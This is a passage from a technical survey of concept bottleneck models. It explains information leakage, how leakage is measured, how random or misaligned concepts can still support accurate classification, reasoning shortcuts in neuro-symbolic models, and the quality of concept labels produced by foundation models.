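Researchers disagree about whether to call this leakage, largely because they define the term differently. Parisini and colleagues write that hard, independently trained models cannot leak, by definition. Mahinpei and colleagues say that hard concepts can carry more information than intended, and Sun, Yuan and colleagues call this leakage in *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024). *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) also describes leakage through hard concepts, though weaker than through soft ones. If leakage means information beyond the true value of a concept, a hard variable that is always right has none. The random concepts are informative because their true values together describe the image. A hard variable can still leak in this sense if its mistakes follow a pattern, such as when a model wrongly predicts black wings mostly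 for one species.

The number of concepts matters even more in recent models, many of which take their concepts from written phrases. These models use a vision-language network, which turns images and phrases into lists of numbers called embeddings. An image and a phrase that describes it get similar embeddings, and the score for a concept is the similarity between the two. Even a meaningless phrase produces a score. In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, a 2023 paper on choosing such phrases, a model using 512 strings of random English words classified birds as accurately as one using 512 attributes written by the language model GPT-3. With only 64 strings, the model using random words did much worse.

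Simple algebra explains why large numbers of random phrases work. Each score is a weighted sum of the embedding's d numbers. With d different scores there are d equations in d unknowns, and solving them recovers the whole embedding. *VLG-CBM* (2024) contains a theorem about this for a concept layer with random, untrained weights. Suppose a linear classifier with weights w works directly on the embedding, and another tries to imitate it using only k random concept scores. The expected squared error of the imitation is at most:

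λ_max × (1 − k/d) × ‖w‖² when k is less than d, and 0 otherwise

Here λ_max is the largest variance of the embeddings in any direction, and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The bound falls linearly as concepts are added and reaches zero when there are as many concepts as dimensions.

Wang and Paschke (2026), in *Concept Flow Models*, state a related proposition. If flat boundaries can separate the classes in a d-dimensional embedding space, an ordinary bottleneck with random concepts very probably keeps them separable once the number of concepts reaches some fixed multiple of d. The paper proposes replacing the single bottleneck with a decision tree. A first node might use its own concepts to separate animals from vehicles, and a later one might use others to separate cats from dogs. Since each node sees only its own concepts, each needs a number proportional to d, so a tree with m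 nodes needs a number proportional to m × d. If the multiple were 1, an embedding with 512 numbers would need 512 random concepts in a single bottleneck and 2,048 in a tree with four nodes. The proposition applies only to exact scores, not to yes-or-no answers.

Their tests with random dictionary phrases show the same pattern, though random concepts become useful well before their number reaches d. On everyday images in ten classes, with a 512-number embedding, an ordinary bottleneck using 64 random phrases reached 89.8% accuracy, compared with about 94.6% for a linear classifier on the embedding itself. A four-node tree reached 76.0% when its nodes shared 64 phrases and 88.9% when each node had its own 64. On a much larger task with 1,000 classes, 1,000 random phrases gave the ordinary bottleneck 72.8%, almost the same as the 73.0% from the embedding itself. The tree still reached 69.6%,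 so it only partly reduces the usefulness of random concepts.

*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) describes a further problem in models whose two stages are both linear. The concept predictor multiplies the embedding z by a table of weights W_c, and the label predictor multiplies the result by W_f, so the output is W_f W_c z. This is equivalent to multiplying z by a single table, so the model can behave like a linear classifier with no concepts. Such models scored over 85% on a set of photographs in 100 classes even when their "concepts" were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law. After Tapli and colleagues added a nonlinear step to the concept predictor, replacing relevant concepts with random ones lowered the score by about 25 percentage points.

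### Why the obvious cures failed

Information can still leak when the concept predictor is trained without access to the label. Margeloiu and colleagues suggested this precaution in 2021 after finding extra label information in jointly trained models. In the digit experiment, the concept predictor was trained without the odd and even labels, but its scores still contained information about the images. The label predictor, trained afterwards, used the part of that information that helped distinguish odd from even.

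More concept labels may not help either. *GlanceNets* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2022) considers a version of the experiment in which a model learns its concepts only from 4s and 5s and then has to judge the other digits. It treats leakage here as a result of giving the model inputs unlike its training data. The features that distinguish a 4 from a 5 are statistically related to the features of other digits, so the better the concept variables capture 4s and 5s, the more they can reveal about the other digits.

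Another idea is to give the missing information its own variable. Mahinpei and colleagues added a third, unnamed variable to the three-number model, hoping that joint training would use it for z. Joint training did not do this reliably. Across repeated runs, the spare variable predicted whether z was positive with an AUC of 0.4, give or take 0.4. An AUC near 0 is as informative as one near 1, because the ranking is simply reversed, so some runs may have stored z there with its sign reversed. But the named variables still predicted z with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69, and in some runs the spare variable also picked up information about x and y.

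The spare variable slightly reduced the leakage caused by the missing concept, but the training penalty did not require the model to keep z out of the named variables. Without the spare variable, the named variables had predicted z with AUCs of about 0.75. In a model that had all three concepts, the AUCs were 0.64 and 0.66, so some leakage between concepts remained even when none was missing.

Mahinpei and colleagues also tested decorrelation, using a method called concept whitening from Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020). It makes the variables in one layer uncorrelated and rotates them so that chosen concepts line up with chosen variables. The task was to predict whether a digit from 1 to 6 was less than 4. The researchers lined up two variables with "is a 1" and "is a 2", and left out "is a 3". They trained a separate network to recover the concepts from one variable at a time. It could recover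 any of the three from any variable with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 83% for always answering "no".

This is partly because each "variable" in this method is a grid of numbers. The usual tests of whitening reduce the grid to a single number, which can look pure even when the rest of the grid holds information about other concepts. The final layer of this network received only the average of each grid, so the test shows what the grids contained but not how much of it the prediction used.

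Variables can also be uncorrelated and still depend on each other. Suppose u is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and v is u². Their correlation is zero, because v is just as high when u is −1 as when it is 1, but u determines v exactly. Mahinpei and colleagues therefore recommend reducing the mutual information between concept variables, not just their correlation, when the concepts themselves are independent. They warn that even then, a single variable could encode several independent concepts.

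## How is leakage measured?

The experiments so far detected leakage through its effects, such as above-chance accuracy with concepts that should have been useless. Formal measures quantify leakage, usually in bits, and are meant to separate the information a variable carries about its own concept from any other information it carries. An invented example with four inputs can be worked out by hand.

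### Four inputs

Suppose the four inputs are equally likely, and each has a concept c and a label y. The concept predictor gives each input a soft score, ĉ.

| Input | True concept c | Label y | Soft score ĉ | Rounded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |

Every rounded score matches the true concept, so concept accuracy is 100%. The true concept doesn't help to predict the label, because each value of c occurs once with y = 0 and once with y = 1. The soft score is different for every input, so it settles the label completely:

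I(y; c) = H(y) − H(y | c) = 1 − 1 = 0 bits

I(y; ĉ) = H(y) − H(y | ĉ) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

Information about the label is not always leakage, however. In the clinic example, where every knee in the two higher grades had a bone spur and no other knee did, a perfect "bone spur" variable carries 1 bit about the grade, as it should. The conditional measure from the tree-based method of Ragkousis and Parbhoo therefore counts only what the score adds to the true concept:

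I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

For the four inputs this is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. For the perfect spur variable it is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. Rounding the scores for the four inputs also makes it zero, because the rounded score only repeats c.

The formula counts information whether or not the label predictor can use it. A linear label predictor that receives only this score can apply only one cutoff, for example predicting y = 1 above 0.15. With that cutoff, it classifies three of the four inputs correctly, although the score contains enough information to classify all four.

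The formula also leaves out information unrelated to the label. Suppose that 0.2 and 0.9 marked bright images instead of images with y = 1, and that brightness had nothing to do with the label. I(y; ĉ | c) would then be zero, but an agent trying to raise the score would still do better with bright images. The relevant quantity for this agent is I(x; ĉ | c), which measures all the information the score contains about the input x beyond the concept. It is 1 bit in both versions of the example. Most published measures refer to the label or to other concepts because the researchers who proposed them were studying classifiers.

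### One concept at a time

Parisini and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026, define two scores. The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) compares how much the predicted concept and the true concept reveal about the label. Apart from scaling, the score for one concept is:

I(y; ĉ) − I(y; c)

A model's CTL is the average over its concepts. For the four inputs, the unscaled value is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

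The interconcept leakage score (ICL) makes the same comparison for pairs of concepts. Again apart from scaling, the score for concepts i and j is:

I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)

The score must subtract the second term because true concepts are often related. Birds with black wings tend to have black tails, so accurate variables for the two will share information even without leakage. To apply the score to the four inputs, suppose that y is also a named concept and that the model predicts it perfectly with a hard variable. The true concepts c and y are independent, but the soft score for c determines y, so the unscaled ICL is 1 bit.

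Interconcept leakage can interfere with corrections. If the variable for joint narrowing also carries information about bone spurs, a radiologist who corrects the "bone spur" variable leaves the old information about spurs in the joint narrowing variable. The label predictor then receives both the corrected value and traces of the mistaken one.

The CTL is close to the conditional measure but not equivalent to it. The information that c and ĉ together give about the label is the same whichever of them comes first, so:

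I(y; c) + I(y; ĉ | c) = I(y; ĉ) + I(y; c | ĉ)

Rearranging this gives:

I(y; ĉ) − I(y; c) = I(y; ĉ | c) − I(y; c | ĉ)

The unscaled CTL for a concept is therefore the leakage minus the information the true concept adds about the label once the predicted concept is known. A poor concept predictor makes the subtracted term larger, which can hide leakage.

The two can cancel completely, as the clinic example shows. The grade there depends on whether a knee has a spur and on a second finding that separates the two grades within each pair. If the "bone spur" variable tracked the second finding instead, it would carry 1 bit about the grade, as much as the true spur does. The difference would be zero even though the variable carried no information about spurs, while the conditional measure would be 1 bit. Concept accuracy would also reveal this problem, because the variable would be wrong about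 spurs half the time. The CTL is therefore easier to interpret when concept accuracy is high.

Parisini and colleagues compared their leakage scores with how models behaved when someone corrected the models' concepts, using eight datasets that included the bird photographs and a set of skin images. The scores strongly predicted this behavior, and did so better than earlier measures. This is consistent with the cartoon-robot model, which lost accuracy when corrections removed the extra information in its concept scores.

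Parisini and colleagues also examined concept embedding models, which represent each concept with a list of numbers instead of one score. These lists are designed to carry extra information about the label, but they found that the lists also carried extra information about other concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga considers the evidence often inconclusive on the separate question of whether leakage makes a model harder for people to interpret.

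### All the concepts together

Scores for single concepts and pairs can miss information that several variables carry jointly. Suppose y is a coin toss and the image has an irrelevant feature u, such as a dark background, which is equally likely to be present or absent. One concept variable stores u in its second digit, and another uses its second digit to store whether u and y match. Neither digit alone helps to predict y, and the two digits are independent. If the true concepts are unrelated to u and y, the CTL and ICL are both zero, but a label predictor with both variables can determine y exactly.

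Applying the conditional measure to all the variables at once would detect this code. However, the result is hard to estimate from limited data, and this gets much harder as the number of variables grows.

A simple way to estimate mutual information is to divide the range of each number into bins and count how often each label occurs in each combination of bins. Take 1,000 images, a label that is a coin toss, and concept values that have nothing to do with it. The true mutual information is zero. With ten equally filled bins per number, the method would give roughly these results on average:

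| Numbers per image | Combinations of bins | Images per combination | Estimated information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | less than 0.01 bits |
| 2 | 100 | 10 | 0.08 bits |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.6 bits |
| 16 | 10¹⁶ | almost always 0 | 1 bit |

With 16 numbers, nearly every image has a combination that no other image shares. The combination then appears to determine the label, so the method gives the maximum possible leakage even when there is none. Keeping ten images per combination would require 10¹⁷ images. The concept embedding models that Skirzyński and colleagues trained on robots used 16 numbers for each concept, so a model with 12 concepts passed on 192 numbers.

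Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, estimate the same conditional quantity, I(y; ĉ | c), using classifiers to avoid counting combinations. One classifier learns to predict the label from the true concepts, and another from the true and predicted concepts together. Each classifier's log-loss, its average penalty in bits on test examples, estimates the remaining uncertainty about the label. The estimated leakage is the first classifier's log-loss minus the second's.

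Testing on new examples prevents a classifier from gaining credit for memorising the training data, as the bins in effect do. But a classifier's expected log-loss equals the true remaining uncertainty only if its probabilities are perfect, and otherwise exceeds it. Let e₁ be this excess for the classifier with the true concepts and e₂ the excess for the classifier with both sets. On average, the method gives:

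estimated leakage = I(y; ĉ | c) + e₁ − e₂

The second classifier has more inputs and a harder pattern to learn, so e₂ may well be larger than e₁. The estimate is then too low and can even be negative, which is impossible for true mutual information.

Overconfidence alone can produce a negative estimate. Suppose two labels are equally likely given the true concepts, so the first classifier's log-loss is 1 bit. The second classifier is right 75% of the time but always gives its answer a probability of 99%. Its log-loss is 1.67 bits, and the estimated leakage is −0.67 bits. If it gave its answers a probability of 75%, it would be right just as often, but its log-loss would fall to 0.81 bits and the estimate would rise to 0.19 bits. Makonnen and colleagues therefore adjust each classifier's probabilities with temperature scaling, which makes them more or less extreme without changing which label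 is most probable.

The researchers tested the measure on artificial data in which they could control the leakage. Each example had 500 or 2,500 input features. The first b features influenced the true concepts, and the rest influenced both the label and the soft concept values. They calculated these soft values directly, without training a network, to include a chosen set of extra features. As b increases, fewer features remain to leak, so a good estimate of leakage should fall.

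The tests covered 30 values of b, with 50 or 200 concepts, two levels of noise and between 500 and 10,000 examples. The estimates fell as expected in nearly all the tests, though sometimes unevenly. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, was the most reliable classifier. A small neural network did reasonably well when there was little noise. A few estimates were negative, all in the smallest setting.

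These results show that the estimate usually moves in the right direction, but not that it gives the right number of bits. The measure also behaved as the researchers expected in a preliminary test on jointly trained CBMs with soft concepts, where they varied λ, the weight on concept errors. They checked the estimates against the leakage they had put into the data, which leaves open how well the measure predicts the effect of corrections.

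### Measures based on relevance

Researchers can avoid estimating mutual information by checking whether irrelevant concepts help a classifier. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) orders the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, starting with the weakest. It then trains one linear classifier on the true values of the first few concepts and another on the model's predicted values for the same concepts, and repeats the comparison with more and more concepts. The score, LEAK, is zero if the classifier trained on predicted values never does better than the one trained on true values, and close to 1 if the predicted values leak a great deal.

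For the four inputs, a linear classifier can get only two right from the true concept but three from the soft score, so the LEAK score would be above zero. The gap is smaller than it would be for a more flexible classifier, because a linear classifier cannot get all four right from the soft score. The LEAK score would not detect a code that a linear classifier can't use at all, even if the model's own label predictor could use it.

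*Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin, 2025) defines leakage as a decision that rests on irrelevant information, and proposes a metric called Irrelevant Concept Contribution (ICC). In the four-input case, the only concept is irrelevant to the label, so any success the model has comes from that concept.

This idea of leakage is broader than the conditional measure. Schoen and colleagues would count the use of an irrelevant concept as leakage even when the model has the concept's value exactly right. The difference matters for models with many meaningless concepts, like those in the digit experiment.

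Schoen and colleagues used the metric to compare architectures, training methods and ways of reaching a decision. On commonly used image datasets, they matched the best accuracy using only relevant concepts that counted in favour of the decision. This is evidence that a classifier can be as accurate without irrelevant concepts on those datasets, but it doesn't show whether correcting the concepts improves the answer.

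### A low score from a model that bypasses its concepts

Skirzyński and colleagues calculated the CTL and ICL for four architectures on their robot task: a standard CBM, a concept embedding model, a probabilistic CBM and an energy-based model. The probabilistic CBM represents each concept as a probability distribution over lists of numbers. They trained all four on the incomplete concept set, which had six specific foot shapes in place of "pointed or flat".

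In a separate set of runs, they measured how accuracy changed when they replaced the models' concept predictions, first with the models' own answers rounded to yes or no and then with the true values. The figures below, in percentage points, cover only the robots chosen for correction and average the results of replacing up to one, up to three and all of the concepts.

| Model | CTL | ICL | Change with own answers | Change with true values |
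|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 0.0523 | 0.0124 | 0.0 | +27.7 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.0982 | 0.0240 | −18.0 | +9.3 |
| Probabilistic CBM | 0.1084 | 0.0414 | −17.7 | −6.7 |
| Energy-based model | 0.0017 | 0.0000 | −6.0 | +3.5 |

The standard CBM has a CTL above zero, but rounding its concept values did not change its accuracy. Its label predictor was trained on true yes-or-no values, and its accuracy did not depend on the extra information in the concept values. A CTL above zero therefore shows that the concept values contain extra information, not that the model uses it.

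Among the first three models, the ones that leak more benefit less from being given true concept values, as Parisini and colleagues' results would suggest. But there are only three models, and each leakage score comes from a single training run. The probabilistic CBM has another weakness. When someone corrects a concept, the model replaces its prediction with a learned list of numbers for "present" or "absent". For knees, which its concept predictor could not recognise in these small images, the two lists were nearly identical, so a correction had little effect.

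The energy-based model is an exception to the pattern. It has almost no measured leakage, yet it gained much less from true concept values than the standard CBM did, because of how it makes predictions. It scores each combination of image, concepts and label by how badly the parts fit together, and searches for the combination with the lowest score. The score has three terms, which measure the fit between image and label, image and concepts, and concepts and label. For ordinary predictions, Skirzyński and colleagues weighted these terms 1, 1 and 0.01. The label therefore depended almost entirely on the image, so there was no need for the concept values to carry extra information about the label.

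A low leakage score doesn't show that a model uses its concepts to make decisions. The CTL and ICL measure what information the concept variables contain, and those variables can be free of leakage because the model bypasses them. This can't happen in a standard CBM, which computes the answer only from the concepts. If a model has another path from the image to the answer, the scores have to be read together with evidence that the answer depends on the concepts.

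When someone corrected a concept, the energy-based model switched to weights of 0, 0 and 3, so its answer depended on the concepts alone. With a concept set that matched the labelling rule, the model was right on 87.3% of robots before any correction. When one concept per robot could be corrected, accuracy fell to 85.0%, because the switch discarded the information the model had been getting from the image. Accuracy rose to 91.0% only when all the concepts could be corrected.

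In another test, Skirzyński and colleagues retrained the energy-based model on the incomplete concept set with the two concept terms switched off, so that it no longer learned the concepts. Its accuracy rose in all four runs, by about 8 points on average. Learning the concepts had made the model's internal description of the image less useful for telling the robots apart, even though the leakage scores had not indicated a problem.

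## Do the variables keep the meaning of their names?

A concept variable can carry extra information and still track its concept. Suppose a variable named "white tail" is high for every white tail and low for every other, but slightly higher in bright pictures. It leaks information about brightness, but its name is accurate. Now suppose the variable gives only a yes or no and responds to white chests. If nearly all the white-chested birds in a set of photographs also have white tails, and few other birds do, the variable will almost always be right about the tail and carry hardly any information beyond the true concept. Its leakage score will be low even though its name is wrong. This fault is drift in meaning, where a variable responds to something other than the concept it is named after. An agent trying to raise the leaky variable would produce white tails in bright light, while an agent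 trying to raise the other would produce white chests.

Leakage and the mixing of different concepts also vary separately in trained models. Debole and colleagues compared 75 such models in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* They found no correlation between the LEAK score and how much the variables mixed up different concepts, but concept accuracy correlated strongly with this mixing.

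### Which part of the picture matters

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) looked for the parts of a photograph that each concept prediction depended on. They used saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a network's output. Their main method, Integrated Gradients, gradually turns a meaningless image into the photograph and adds up how strongly each pixel affects the output at each step. They applied it to bird photographs on which the models had predicted the concepts correctly.

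The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and none of the methods tested marked the leg for "leg colour". Both joint and independent training produced these misplaced maps, so pressure from the label can't be the whole explanation. The knee experiments show how much that pressure matters elsewhere. Given only one of the ten findings as its concept, a joint model graded knees with an error of 0.44 to 0.50, while the true value of that finding alone gave 0.59 to 0.80, so the joint model had stored extra information about the grade. An independent model did about as well as the true finding, so it had gained no such advantage, yet the independent bird models still had misplaced maps.

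Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*, found that different concepts often shared a saliency map. In one photograph of a sparrow, the maps for brown upperparts, a striped breast and a short bill were similar. Someone who saw only the breast map could easily conclude that the model had used the right part of the image. The models also predicted bill length without needing visual information about the bill.

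Saliency maps are weak evidence, however, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing methods are unsuited to bottleneck models. A map shows where a network is sensitive but not what it detects there. The bird labels are also a problem because they record the attributes of the species. A bird with its legs in long grass still has a label for leg colour, and anything that identifies the species will predict it. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* that without tests on other kinds of data, such as individually labelled images, people may wrongly assume that CBMs can't learn concepts from the right features.

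### Hiding the tail

A more direct test is to change the picture. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, 2024) covered parts of photographs with black patches and measured how much each concept's predicted probability changed. If a variable tracks the tail, covering the tail should change its probability much more than covering the head does.

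On birds, covering the relevant part changed a prediction by 0.113 on average, and covering an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. The researchers ran the same test on photographs of everyday scenes, where the concepts were ten kinds of object, such as bowls and spoons. Covering an object changed the prediction for its concept by 0.144, and covering a different object changed it by 0.095. A black patch might disturb any prediction, but patches of average colour gave similar results on the birds. Most confident predictions about tails barely changed even when a patch hid everything within a distance of 30% of the image's width from the tail.

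Raman and colleagues suggest that the models infer what the tail looks like from the chest or body, perhaps because the tail is hidden in some training photographs. A birdwatcher would do the same, and it makes the classifier more accurate. But the "white tail" variable could then stay high even if someone dyed the bird's tail black.

Newer designs helped in one case. In everyday scenes, a probabilistic CBM's predictions changed three times as much when the researchers covered the right object as when they covered a wrong one, though both changes were small (0.024 and 0.008). On birds, its predictions changed by nearly the same amount either way. The same was true of a model with automatically generated concept labels, whose predictions changed by 0.053 for the right part and 0.052 for a wrong one.

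A harsher test used simple drawings with up to eight positions, each holding a triangle or a square. The shapes were independent of one another, so looking at one position could not help a model predict another. All the models reached perfect accuracy on both concepts and labels. The researchers then let a search algorithm change any pixel outside a concept's own region to move that concept's prediction as far as possible. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average change was at least 0.4 in every model and above 0.9 in the deepest ones. They call this measure "locality leakage", although it measures sensitivity to irrelevant pixels, not information leakage. Stopping training early, penalising large weights and training on altered images all failed to make it low without hurting accuracy.

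The search had direct access to the network and could set any pixel, which an agent acting through a camera might not be able to do. Still, the result shows that a variable can be perfectly accurate on ordinary images and yet be high on other inputs where its concept is absent.

### Concepts that occur together

If every red fruit in a dataset is a cherry, "red fruit" and "round fruit" are true of the same images, and no amount of such data can teach a model the difference. Weaker correlations create the same temptation. Raman and colleagues derive a limit on how often a concept predictor would err if it ignored its own concept and used others as clues. Suppose it has s clues. Each is present in at least a share β of the images, and when a clue is present it gives the right answer at least 1 − α of the time. The error is then at most:

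α + (1 − β)^s

The second term is the chance that an image contains no clue, if clues occur independently. With ten clues that each appear in 30% of images and mislead 2% of the time, the limit is 0.02 + 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.05. A "white tail" variable could therefore be right about 95% of the time without ever using the tail.

Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher studied concept correlation and its effects in 2023. Furby and colleagues summarise the evidence on correlated but unrelated concepts in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* They report that CBMs tend to learn the combinations of concepts in their training data. For example, a model whose training data shows white chests only with white tails may treat the two as one concept.

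A classifier that uses these relationships can be easier for a person to correct. In *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (2024), Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik found that correcting concepts raised accuracy more when the concepts were more strongly correlated. But using the relationships can also weaken the link between a variable and its own concept.

More varied data reduces the problem. Raman and colleagues measured the largest difference in a concept's predicted value between images with the same true value for that concept. When the training data included half of the available combinations of concepts, this difference fell to 0.06 on drawings with eight shapes and 0.14 on the photographs. But the number of possible combinations doubles with each added yes-or-no concept, so 112 independent concepts would have about 5 × 10³³ combinations.

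### When the labels fit two readings

Without concept labels, even complete data may leave a variable's meaning open. Suppose a model has two concepts, a and b, and must say whether exactly one of them is true. A fixed rule computes the answer from the concepts, and training checks only the answer. The model could learn the opposite of each concept:

| True a | True b | Correct answer | Model's a | Model's b | Model's answer |
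|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | no | no | no | no |

Every row of the table has the right answer and the wrong concepts. The table covers all possible cases, so more examples of the same kind would not reveal the error. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) analyse failures like this, called reasoning shortcuts, in which a model reaches accurate labels through concepts with unintended meanings. They studied neuro-symbolic models, which combine a neural network with logical rules.

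*Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025) reports an experiment with this rule on images of handwritten 0s and 1s. All 20 training runs produced models that gave the right answers, but 11 of those models read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0. If an agent were built on one of those 11 models and had the goal of making the first digit a 1, it would try to make that digit a 0.

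The models were also highly confident in the wrong reading, because they predicted the two digits independently. If a model's predictions reflected the ambiguity, then for a 0 followed by a 1 it would give a probability of one half to "0, 1" and one half to "1, 0". Each digit on its own would then be equally likely to be a 0 or a 1. But if the model treats the digits as independent, those same probabilities also allow "0, 0" and "1, 1", so the correct answer gets a probability of only one half. Training for accurate answers therefore pushes the model towards high confidence in one reading.

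Another task can remove the ambiguity. Suppose the label is the sum of two digits from 0 to 9, and the model uses the same concept predictor for both images. A single label settles little: as *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) notes, nine pairs add up to 10, from 1 and 9 to 9 and 1. The labels together settle everything if the data include pairs of the same digit. Let r(d) be the model's reading of digit d. For a pair of d's to get the right sum:

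r(d) + r(d) = 2d, so r(d) = d

If the label records only whether the sum is odd or even, the model fits every label as long as it reads every odd digit as odd and every even digit as even, or swaps the two throughout. Either way, each of the ten digits has five acceptable readings, so 2 × 5¹⁰, or 19,531,250, complete sets of readings fit all the labels, and only one of them is correct.

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, extend the analysis to models that also have to learn the rule. This can add many more shortcuts, because a wrong rule can compensate for a wrong reading of the concepts. They also prove that if no wrong pairing of a fixed reading with a fixed rule fits the data, every model that fits the data perfectly has the intended meaning. The proof assumes that the input determines the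 true concepts, that those concepts determine the label, and that the label predictor never becomes more certain when probability is spread over several sets of concept values.

Bortolotti and colleagues define "intended meaning" broadly. The variables in these models start without names, so they accept any order of the variables and any reversible recoding of each one, provided the label predictor undoes the change. A model that learns the opposite of a concept still counts as having learned the intended meaning if its rule is adjusted to match. The swap in the table counts as a shortcut only because the rule was fixed in advance. A person who notices that a variable is reversed can allow for it, but a goal to raise that variable would have the opposite effect from the one its designers wanted.

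The experiments agree with the theory. The models below had no concept labels. Results are given as F1 scores, which account for both false positives and false negatives and reach 1 for perfect predictions. The last task was to classify computer-generated scenes of simple objects by a logical formula.

| Task | Is the rule supplied? | Label score | Concept score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | no | 0.98 | 0.99 |
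| Whether the sum is odd | no | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Whether the sum is odd | yes | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Scenes of objects | no | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Scenes of objects | yes | 0.99 | 0.25 |

A standard CBM has concept labels, which should rule out most of these wrong readings. Bortolotti and colleagues tested how well the labels do this when some combinations of concepts are missing. They trained a model to judge whether the sum of two digits was odd, but left out every pair with an even digit followed by an odd one. The remaining pairs fit a shortcut that replaces each digit with 0 if it is even and 1 if it is odd, then subtracts the second number from the first. This gives 0 for two evens or two odds and 1 for an odd digit followed by an even one, but −1 instead of 1 for the missing pairs.

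| Concept labels | Direct training in the rule | Score on familiar pairs | Score on missing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | no | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| none | yes | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| all | no | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| all | yes | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Even with full concept labels, the model got most of the missing pairs wrong, because its training never showed the label predictor how to handle them. The model needed both the right concepts and direct examples of how those concepts determine the label. Other common remedies, such as rewarding the model for keeping enough information to reconstruct the image, did not make the concepts more accurate.

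*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. The rule "exactly one of a and b" is symmetrical because reversing both concepts leaves it unchanged. A little outside information can break a symmetry. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* uses one labelled image of each digit as an anchor and favours readings in which the images resemble their anchors. In the experiment with 0s and 1s, a single labelled 0 would be enough to choose between the two readings, provided the model recognises other 0s as similar to it.

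### Labels from foundation models

Concept labels can fix a meaning only if they are right. Many recent CBMs get their labels from foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data. Debole and colleagues tested three foundation models, giving each the same concepts that the original datasets used. CLIP scores how well a phrase matches an image, Grounding DINO finds objects that a phrase describes, and LLaVA-Phi3 answers questions about images.

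On birds, an average of 97% of the attributes Grounding DINO marked were right (its precision), and it found 90% of those present (its recall). On photographs of celebrities' faces, LLaVA-Phi3 was the best of the three, with a precision of 69% and a recall of 67%. The worst results came from computer-generated scenes of coloured shapes, even though the concepts were as simple as "red wall" and "blue object". CLIP had a precision of 32% and a recall of 30% there, and LLaVA-Phi3 had 13% for both. The researchers suspect that these scenes were too unlike the models' training data.

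They then trained CBMs on these labels and on the original ones. The tasks were to detect a red pill-shaped object in the scenes, classify the faces as male or female, and name each bird's species. The CLIP rows below are for one of the two designs that used CLIP.

| Images | Source of concept labels | Task score (F1) | Concept AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes | original dataset | 0.99 | 0.99 |
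| Coloured shapes | CLIP | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| Faces | original dataset | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Faces | CLIP | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| Birds | original dataset | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Birds | CLIP | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Birds | Grounding DINO | 0.60 | 0.79 |

With CLIP's labels, the models did their tasks about as well as the ordinary CBMs, or better, but their concept scores ranked images worse than random guessing would. If this result is taken at face value, images without a concept tended to score higher on it than images that had it.

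All three annotators were small models, and the researchers say that larger ones might do better, at greater cost. Much more capable models are available now, so the figures are a poor guide to how good a model's labels can be. They still show, as the knee model with a small λ did, that a model's final predictions can be accurate when its concepts are wrong.

### A definition of matching meanings

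So far, "the right meaning" has had no exact definition. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, propose one based on what would happen if a person could change the scene. Imagine a set of knobs, each of which controls one human concept in the scene: one changes the colour of the tail, another the colour of the chest. The person turns a knob and watches the model's variables. A variable m is aligned with a human concept g if it has the form:

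m = μ(g, n)

Here n is random noise unrelated to anything else, and the function μ must meet two conditions. First, while g stays fixed, turning the other knobs does not affect m. Second, as g increases, the average value of m either always rises or always falls.

The "white tail" variable that responds to chests fails the first condition. A variable for size that reads 5 for small birds, 1 for medium ones and 3 for large ones meets the first condition but fails the second. It contains all the information about size, but a person would struggle to see what its values meant. The definition therefore requires more than disentanglement, a property discussed in machine learning that corresponds to the first condition alone.

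The knobs change the scene, so turning them tests the concept predictor, which a radiologist's corrections bypass. Marconato and colleagues also prove that aligned variables do not leak. Variables that do not leak can still be misaligned, since the scrambled size variable need not leak anything.

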